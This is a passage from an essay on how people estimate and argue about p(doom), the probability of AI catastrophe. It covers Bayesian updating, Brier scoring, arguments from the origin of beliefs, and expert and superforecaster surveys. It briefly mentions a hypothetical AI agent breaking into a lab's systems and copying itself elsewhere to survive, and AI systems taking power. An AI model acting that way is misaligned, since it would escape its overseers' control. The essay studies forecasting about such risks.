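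| | Sceptic | Pessimist | Pessimist's odds ÷ sceptic's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1% | 30% | 42 |
| After one such result | 3% | 56% | 42 |
| After five such results | 71% | 99% | 42 |
| After five equally strong results the other way | 0.004% | 0.2% | 42 |

The first result widens the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 53, but the ratio of their odds doesn't change. The pessimist's odds remain about 42 times the sceptic's however much evidence arrives, because both people multiply their odds by the same number each time. Their percentages come together only when strong evidence pushes both close to 0% or 100%. The five results also have to be independent, so five newspaper stories about one test count as a single result.

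People's initial estimates do differ this much. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a credence in doom of only a few percent and reports that the philosopher David Manley once gave about 30%. A commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, and noted that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. Someone starting from that estimate would need thirteen independent results as strong as the one in the example to get above 10%.

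Bayes' rule can't determine whether the commenter chose the right starting probability. But he gave a reason for his number, so a critic can dispute that reason by replying that none of the mammals he cited was building something more intelligent than itself.

The constant ratio of 42 between their odds also depends on the two people agreeing about what the evidence means. If the sceptic thinks that developers who find a fault early will learn to fix it, she may regard the worrying test result as half as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Her credence then falls to about 0.5% while the pessimist's rises to 56%, and his odds are now about 255 times hers. Both have followed the rule correctly. A forecaster's social position could affect the prior, the likelihood ratio or both, and the arithmetic will carry that effect into the answer without correcting it. Keeping the numbers can still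 give the two of them a way to find out whether they disagree about the prior, the likelihood ratio or both.

### Keeping score

Vague predictions are harder to correct than precise ones. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's old statements about AI, including a 2023 remark about its progress, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander's criticism is hard to dismiss because the statements are attributed and dated. But "I doubt it" could mean 40% or 2%, and those would be very different mistakes.

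The programmer Armin Ronacher made himself accountable without giving a number. In *P(doom)* (2026), he wrote down his views so that he could look back at them in a year or two. He thought the world was nowhere close to having an AI agent that would break into a lab's central systems and copy itself elsewhere to survive. If an agent does this in 2027, his readers will know that he was wrong, but they won't be able to tell how wrong because he gave no probability.

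In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of measuring how wrong a probability forecast is. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and announces *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 10% and announces 10%, she expects to score 0.09. She expects 0.10 if she announces zero to sound reassuring, and 0.25 if she announces 50% to cause alarm. Averaging the scores of all her forecasts also stops her from showing off only the good ones. Harford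 recalls that Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, used heavy advertising to show off only his good forecasts.

For extinction the method breaks down. If everyone dies, nobody is left to write down the 0.81. Anyone who is around to do the scoring lives in a future where extinction did not happen, and there a forecast of *q* scores *q*², which is lowest at zero. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore announce 0% whatever she believed, while one who was right to be alarmed could never get the credit. (This does not apply to every outcome that people include in p(doom). If AI systems took power and left people alive, the survivors could do the sums.)

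Survival does little to discredit the alarmed forecaster. An alarmed forecaster who puts the risk of extinction over the decade to 2036 at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives it a 99% chance. If people are still here in 2036, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 in the sceptic's favour, which would hardly change anyone's mind about which of them had judged the danger better.

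Forecasters can use short-range questions as proxies for long-range ones. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project on smaller disasters that Harford described, the forecasters are AI systems. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but readers can start to judge much sooner whether to trust the project's forecasts of a thousand deaths.

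Proxies work best where the pessimist and the sceptic disagree about the near future. Suppose they forecast twenty separate AI accidents, with the pessimist giving each a 30% chance and the sceptic 5%. If five happen, the pessimist's average Brier score is 0.19 and the sceptic's is 0.23, so the pessimist does better, because lower scores are better. If only one happens, the sceptic does better, with 0.05 against the pessimist's 0.11. But somebody still has to judge how accidents bear on the risk of extinction. A disaster that killed a thousand people might be evidence that AI systems are hard to control, or it might frighten governments into controlling them.

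### Does it matter where a belief came from?

When nobody can score a forecast, people judge the forecaster instead. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the September warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares and their products were quickly becoming popular. A defender may answer that this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, was right that benzene is a ring, though he said he got the idea from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail.

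Benthall doesn't quite commit the fallacy. He grants that such fears long predate the share sales, and he has other objections, for instance that it is unclear what could be "similarly bad" to human extinction. But some critics do infer directly from the companies' interests that the danger is invented, and the defence is correct against them.

A stronger argument from origins casts doubt on a belief without concluding that it is false. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines that you find out someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but if the pill is the only reason you believe it, you should stop trusting the belief until you have looked it up. You would believe he lost whether or not he did, though the pill is no evidence that he won.

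Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then an insider issues a warning. If insiders have an 80% chance of warning when the danger is serious and a 20% chance when it is not, your credence should rise to about 31% by Bayes' rule. If their friends and colleagues expect warnings, and this raises the 20% to 60%, your credence should rise to only about 13%. If both chances are 80%, it should stay at 10%. However bad the influences on an insider, a warning should lower your credence only if insiders are less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not.

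Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). Green presents the letter partly as an answer to people who ask whether the fear is just hype from AI companies. Terence Tao, who hosted Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the industry. Company profits are therefore a poor explanation for the signatures. The signatories have watched AI overtake people in their own field, so they are good witnesses to its speed. That experience less clearly qualifies them to judge whether AI will kill everyone, and mathematicians who fear for their profession may find wider fears easier to believe.

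The origin of an estimate matters less when its author also gives reasons. Carlsmith publishes a reason for each of his premises, so readers can test those reasons and largely ignore his friendships. But if someone posts only "10%", readers can only assess the person. A defender who calls that number a report of one person's state of mind therefore can't dismiss questions about the person as a fallacy, since by that definition the number describes the person.

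### Where Bayes and situated knowledge meet

Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, consider how far subjective probability is compatible with feminist and decolonial ideas about knowledge. Their article introduces a special issue of *Computational Culture* and discusses statistics and machine learning, not AI catastrophe. They find the closest fit in the prior, because a subjective prior openly brings somebody's experience into the calculation. They also point out that Bayes and Laplace contrasted human judgement with God's complete knowledge to stress how partial human knowledge is. Schindler and colleagues call this an inverse of the god trick.

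In one example, they take the ten most common substantial words in the special issue and compare how often each word occurs with the number of articles it appears in. An ordinary statistical method draws one straight line through the ten points. They observe that this line seems authoritative, although the contributors' choice of words was not governed by any law. The Bayesian method produces thousands of possible lines, and a plot of 500 of them shows how uncertain the relationship is.

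The example also shows how much a prior can affect the answer. The single line starts at about four articles, while the Bayesian lines start, on average, at about one. Schindler and colleagues explain that they expected the starting value to be positive. But under the prior they chose, a value as high as four is also extremely unlikely, which is probably the main reason the answers differ. Readers can notice this only because Schindler and colleagues published the prior.

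Defenders of numerical forecasts also see room for standpoint theory in expert elicitation. A standard book on the subject defines an expert simply as the person whose knowledge someone wants to elicit. Schindler and colleagues suggest choosing people with "epistemic privilege" on the issue, which is the same idea as epistemic advantage. A panel on AI risk might therefore ask data workers, before asking executives, how likely a company is to act on a warning from its lowest-paid staff.

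But the formula's abstraction also makes it hard to include situated knowledge. Bayes' rule is useful in so many fields because it leaves out context. A data worker's 5% and an executive's 5% enter it as the same number, and the result doesn't record how either person reached that estimate. Schindler and colleagues make a related criticism of their own graph. Five hundred lines are less domineering than one, but they all share the same two axes, and some things "do not readily map to numbers."

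The axes are a problem for forecasters too. Schindler and colleagues wonder whether a Bayesian analysis fixes in advance what it studies, since new data change the credences but not the choice of what to measure. They leave this open, because repeated updating does allow for some change. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops. Similarly, the sceptic and the pessimist could update on "doom" for years without noticing that they had left out permanent dictatorship.

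A situated prior can also be a bad one. Another article in the special issue, by Christopher Lawless, deals with Bayesian reasoning about forensic evidence. Schindler and colleagues conclude from it that prejudice and unspoken norms can enter such calculations and lead to abuse. For example, an investigator's prior about a suspect comes from their own life and career, and may be racist.

They describe a Bayes factor, their measure of evidence, too loosely as a ratio of posterior distributions, meaning credences after the evidence has arrived. It is the likelihood ratio, the 3 in the earlier example. The difference matters because the sceptic and the pessimist could agree on the 3 while their credences afterwards were far apart. Evidence can therefore be common ground for people in very different positions, provided they interpret it in the same way.

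Schindler and colleagues write that they have not fully resolved the contradictions between the two traditions and do not want to. Their article partly supports the defence. A credence can be situated knowledge if the person who holds it explains where it came from, but attaching a name to "10%" is not enough.

### Gowers thinks aloud

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, published an account of this kind, several thousand words long, on his blog in October 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal that summer, had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and was founding an institute for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he was no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

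Gowers says that climate change had always troubled him more than AI risk, and that he had resisted reading about AI risk because he was afraid of the duties it might bring. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. Such a fear could keep a person's estimate low for years, and nobody could detect the fear from the estimate.

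He also identifies the argument he began with, that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill people. This was his main argument in January 2025, when he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He now thinks that most of what he said there belonged to the bottom layer of the debate, made up of objections that occur to people at once and have long had replies. A familiar reply to his argument is that a chess program has no desires in the human sense but will still trap its opponent's king. Above the replies are further objections, and so on. Two people who both say 5% may have stopped at different layers, and a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell.

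Gowers names the people who influenced him, so readers can also see that most of them came from one side. They include Tsimerman, Yudkowsky, and Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has moved towards AI safety. At a conference dinner, she gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finished it within 24 hours. Nuño Sempere would want to know who had put the same effort into the opposing case. Gowers says he finds it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he has read.

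He largely provides the answerability that Haraway wanted, and does so mainly in words. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. Critics of p(doom) could reasonably cite him as proof that people can reason carefully about extinction in public without leading with a number. A defender would reply that two numbers, one from before reading the book and one from after, would still have been informative, because "better than I had expected" could describe a small change of mind or a large one. A reader who went from 1% to 3% would be treating the book as about three times likelier to convince if its thesis were true than if it were false. For a reader who went from 1% to 30%, that ratio would be about 42.

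Gowers uses a probability to explain why the institute might be worthwhile. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the mathematicians would reduce the risk, but not of the total risk.

Recht objected that putting numbers on a danger shuts the public out. *Will AI end everything*, a talk given at an effective altruism conference, is a small piece of evidence against this. The speaker explained what went into a personal estimate and ended with a number. The most common response was that the talk helped people feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others. The speaker joked that the estimate may have looked like something a five-year-old could do, and people at such conferences are unusually comfortable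 with probabilities. Still, seeing how one person built an estimate seems to have made it easier for these listeners to disagree with it.

### Figures without an owner

Few people who see a p(doom) in the news also see the reasoning behind it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks in its headline whether it is still worth investing in a pension, without naming anyone who holds the 10% estimate. The article then restates the figure as odds of "almost 90 per cent" that humans will still exist by 2030. A figure in this form can't be defended on the grounds that it is openly someone's own credence.

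An average can obscure whose estimates it combines, because it sounds like one person's view. *On AI Doom* states that "the median AI researcher now puts it above 10%", but the median researcher is only a position in a list of answers. Valentine recommends quoting survey results as one way to avoid misleading people, and notes that such a figure is factually correct but is not the speaker's own answer. The defence of personal credences was not meant to cover such figures, because they describe a group.

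An average of forecasts may not change with new evidence the way one person's belief should. The sceptic at 1% and the pessimist at 30% average 15.5%. After the worrying test result, they are at about 3% and 56%, which average 29.6%. A single person who started at 15.5% and applied Bayes' rule to the same result would be at 35.5%. Averaging the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, removes this discrepancy but also lowers the starting figure to 6.2%. Whoever picks the formula can therefore more than halve the headline figure without either forecaster changing her estimate.

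## Whether forecasters' social position changes their estimates

A group's median also depends on who is in it. If social position affects estimates of AI catastrophe, people in different positions should give different answers to the same question. But organisers have seldom asked different groups the same question, so many of the published figures can't be compared.

### Current figures

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey, since June 2025. Its first members were 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers weighted to match the US population (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

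The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, now more than 800 million people, within five years. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

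The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question. It does compare all three groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest figure although most of them do not work on AI, which counts against the idea that working on AI inflates people's fears.

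The public thought a large accident less likely than experts and superforecasters did, but was gloomier about AI as a whole. In the previous wave, in April and May 2026, only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a share of 57.5% among experts and 69.8% among superforecasters.

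People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the "probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine leaders and prominent thinkers in the field agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, the mean was 34.1%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and one put extinction itself below 10%.

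The summit's 25% and LEAP's 10% are estimates of different things, so they don't show that safety leaders are two and a half times as worried as other experts. The summit question includes futures in which everybody lives comfortably under the permanent rule of machines, while LEAP's includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in charge. LEAP's 10% is also conditional on rapid progress. One reader objected that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

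Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher figures still. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. The dollar threshold is lower than the cost Carlsmith gave for Hurricane Katrina.

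### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older exercise that ran from June to October 2022, allows a cleaner comparison because both groups answered the same questions. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts and then discussed them in teams. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

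The tournament used the same threshold of 10% of humanity as LEAP. In figures from the Economist that Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. (The 4.75% that Shendruk quotes is the median of a third group, the generalists who study existential risk as a whole.)

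| Who answered | When | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 12% |
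| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds in the study reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect this was because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and because forecasts about 2100 could not be proved wrong any time soon. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten what he had been thinking.

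The Forecasting Research Institute later chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work through the disagreement together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. All the concerned participants were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

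The two groups in the tournament differed in their social circles as well as in their knowledge of AI and forecasting, so expertise alone may not explain these gaps. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The report also states that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

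That difference could produce a large gap between the medians by itself. Suppose that everyone who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who had not, and that being an expert made no other difference. The superforecasters' median would then be a fairly ordinary answer among people who had never been to a meetup, higher than about 55% of their answers. The experts' median would be higher than about 86% of them. If those answers varied widely, the two medians could be far apart although expertise had no effect at all. (The 42% covers all the experts, and the share among the 32 AI specialists may have been different.)

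### How the question changes the answer

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". The examples included the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

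The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. The organisers had changed two things at once, and either could have caused the drop. People rarely type 0.00001% into a box that asks for a percentage, and examples as small as 1 in 10 million suggest that such tiny chances are normal answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express a slight worry might therefore choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form, but this would hardly account for a factor of 750,000.

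By comparison, the experts' median for AI catastrophe was only about six times the superforecasters'. A difference in format between two surveys could easily hide or falsely create an effect of that size. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered in the same format, so the format could have produced the gap only if it affected one group more than the other. An employee of the institute guessed that both groups would be less easily swayed than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up tested only the public.

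The wording of a question can affect AI experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey in which some questions took the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others "what is the chance by this year?". The two forms are logically equivalent, but experts answered them differently on every prediction the survey covered.

Even surveys that ask for percentages produce different estimates of public opinion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median American respondent gave a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the college graduates' 2%. But the most common answer in its survey was about 1%. A critic arguing that ordinary people fear AI more than experts do could cite the 15%, while an opponent could cite the 2% or the 1 in 30 million.

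Organisers can get confused as well. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had misreported one result. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, which is not quite the same as predicting the progress itself.

### Who has been right so far

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and four of those questions were about AI progress. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result,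 the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. This is some evidence that the experts knew something. On climate technology, however, the experts did worse. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more of their own technology than outsiders do, which would have made their forecasts better on AI and worse on carbon capture, regardless of how much they knew.

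On the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk. So the results so far give no reason to prefer either the 12% estimate or the 2.1% estimate.

LEAP has produced a more dramatic miss. Between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Its *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median of 277 experts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. The 17 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035, though their question required the AI to work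 independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within a year of the survey. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its model had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents did it in 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

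One surprise at 10% proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But this error was in the same direction as the tournament's errors about AI. Harding warned that comparing results can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares. Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and ordinary Americans gave similar estimates, so they would all have looked reliable if judged by how well they agreed. People within each group disagreed widely, however, and a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

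The forecasters' reasons help in judging the critique. Many of those with high estimates cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians had nearly solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Navier–Stokes, as it later emerged) and could finish in "a year or year and a half". Those with low estimates mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. The claim was nearly right about the date, although a rival company solved the problem first. Anyone who discounted it because of the speaker's position would have made a worse forecast, though one good prediction doesn't establish that insiders are reliable.

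An error about capabilities can lead to an error about catastrophe, since most forecasters think that more powerful AI is more dangerous. When superforecasters in the tournament assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from about 0.2% to 1%. That was still below the AI experts' 3%, so underestimating progress can explain only part of the gap. It explains even less of the roughly 170-fold gap between 20% and 0.12% in the later collaboration.

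Superforecasters have since changed their minds about capabilities more than the experts have. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, LEAP's superforecasters raised their rating by 0.39 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts by 0.20, and the public by 0.07. Assuming AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, and the experts' is 2050. The two groups have moved closer on capabilities, where new evidence arrives every month. This fits the suspicion of Karger and colleagues that the groups still disagree about extinction because they lack feedback on it.

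### The white male effect

A well-known finding about social position and risk runs counter to some criticisms of p(doom). In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans, who rated health risks such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men rated the risks lower on average than white women, non-white women or non-white men did, a pattern researchers came to call the white male effect. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings.

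Most of the difference came from the roughly 30% of white men who rated the risks extremely low. Compared with everyone else, these men were better educated (43% had a degree, against 26%), richer (32% had a household income above $50,000, against 21%) and more conservative (48%, against 33%). They also trusted institutions and authorities more. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that white men stood out again in a new survey of about 1,200 people, though the differences between groups were more complicated than the earlier survey had suggested.

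Flynn and his colleagues thought that power, status and trust explained the white male effect better than biology. People who run hazardous industries, or who benefit from them and feel in control of them, have less reason to see them as threatening. If this applied to AI, privileged people would give lower estimates than others. A critic who thinks that p(doom) is too high because comfortable men produced it would need to explain why their comfort made them more afraid. Someone who takes the white male effect seriously might suspect that the figures are too low.

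The published AI figures don't clearly show the effect. About 78% of LEAP's expert respondents were men, yet the experts thought a major AI accident more likely than the public did. The men who worry about AI may not resemble the confident 30%, who stood out for their trust in authority as well as their income. Rating pesticides from "almost no risk" to "high risk" is also very different from giving a probability for something that has never happened.

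LEAP's organisers already record their experts' gender and continent, because they use both to weight the answers. They could publish the median catastrophe forecasts separately for men and women, and for people inside and outside North America. That would test the effect of social position much more directly than comparing a mostly male panel with the general public, since the experts and the public also differ in what they know.

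### Selection, influence and expertise

Suppose a group of AI safety researchers gives higher estimates of catastrophe risk than a group of economists. The difference could be due to selection, if worried people tend to become safety researchers. It could also be due to social influence, if researchers become more worried because their colleagues are, or to expertise, if they have learned something true about AI that the economists have not. All three can operate at once, and each has a different implication for how seriously to take the researchers' estimates.

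A survey at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of the size of the first two. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They chose a range for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

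Most of the audience's concern was there before Soares spoke. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience's mean started about 34 points above the researchers' mean and rose by about 6 more during the hour's discussion. Some of the 34-point gap may be due to the wording about unimpeded development, or to AI progress in the more than two years between the surveys. But much of it is probably due to selection, since people with no interest in the subject had little reason to attend an evening lecture based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

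Many of the audience had been reading about AI risk for years, so the apparent selection on the night may be the result of earlier influence. If that reading had raised their estimates, the best-read people should have arrived with the highest estimates, but they did not. This is weak evidence against earlier influence because people who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried about it would mostly have stayed at home.

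Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts could see weaknesses in the argument or already knew it. Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't rule out that some people gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous. Attending an hour-long lecture is also different from spending years among worried colleagues.

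In the tournament, people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This counts against technical expertise as the main reason for high estimates, because knowing how language models work wouldn't make anyone more afraid of nuclear weapons. A general outlook on the world must account for some of the variation. The generalists' higher figure for AI extinction also counts against expertise as a complete explanation, because they weren't AI specialists. But experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, so a gloomy outlook can't explain all of the variation.

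Another result suggests that some of the most worried participants misjudged what the others thought. Participants had to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a figure of 1.1% for the fifth of experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts and 32% for the worst fifth. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better.

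This need not mean that the lower estimates are closer to the truth. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an extreme view will tend to predict other people's estimates badly. If a few people in a group gave very high estimates, they would be among the worst at predicting what the others said, even if they were right about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation. The finding also fits social influence, because a person surrounded by worried colleagues gets a misleading picture of what everyone else believes.

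LEAP provides the best evidence that professional position may matter less than critics suppose. In its first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, by a deliberately broad definition, compared with 14% of those invited. When the organisers reduced these respondents' weight to match their share of the invitations, the overall results did not change meaningfully.

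But those waves covered AI's progress, adoption and effects, such as its use of electricity, not extinction. People with and without ties to effective altruism could agree about electricity use in 2030 and still disagree completely about the risk of extinction. Reweighting also can't recover the views of the kinds of people who weren't invited. The organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and 77% of that target population were men and 60% lived in North America.

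### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would follow people before and after they join the AI safety community. Many training programmes have more good applicants than places, so the organisers of an AI safety programme could allocate places by lottery. Before the lottery, they would record each applicant's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, along with credences in steps like Carlsmith's six premises. They would also question similar graduates who had never applied.

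The lottery would divide applicants into three groups. One would study the technical material at an ordinary university, with no introduction to AI safety researchers. Another would study the same material while living and working among them. The third would get no place. Everyone would answer again after one year and after three. A random half would give their probabilities as "1 in X" in every round.

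Suppose, with invented figures, that graduates who never applied start with an estimate of 3% and applicants start at 10%. After a year, the applicants without a place are still at 10%, those who received only technical teaching are at 12%, and those who also joined the community of researchers are at 20%. Selection accounts for the initial difference, with the applicants' odds 3.6 times those of the other graduates. Teaching then multiplied the odds by about 1.2, and joining the community multiplied them by another 1.8. Most of the gap in odds between community members and graduates who never applied would therefore come from who applied.

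Social pressure would not explain all of the further 1.8, because colleagues also pass on evidence. To separate the effects of pressure and evidence, the organisers could ask everyone to predict the results of forthcoming experiments on AI models. If the people in the community became more worried and predicted these results better than the group with teaching alone, they would probably have learned something from their colleagues. If they became more worried without predicting any better, social pressure would be the more likely explanation, at least for the parts of the estimate that such experiments can test.

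The organisers can't assign people a class, gender or nationality at random, but they could run the same course in Nairobi, São Paulo and San Francisco, with the same readings and balance of arguments. If students in the three cities started with different estimates but multiplied their odds by similar amounts, their backgrounds would have affected their priors but not how they interpreted the evidence. If the same lesson on company safety promises raised students' odds in Nairobi and lowered them in San Francisco, the two groups would have interpreted the evidence differently, and the organisers could ask them which experiences led them to do so.

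## Whether marginalised groups know more about AI catastrophe

Even if students in Nairobi finished an AI safety course much more worried than students in San Francisco, that would not show which group was closer to the truth. A standpoint theorist who preferred the Nairobi students' judgement because of their social position would have to show that that position helps them judge the risk of AI catastrophe more accurately. Few if any standpoint theorists have tried to do so, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to reconstruct it from their work on other subjects.

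### What a claim of advantage must specify

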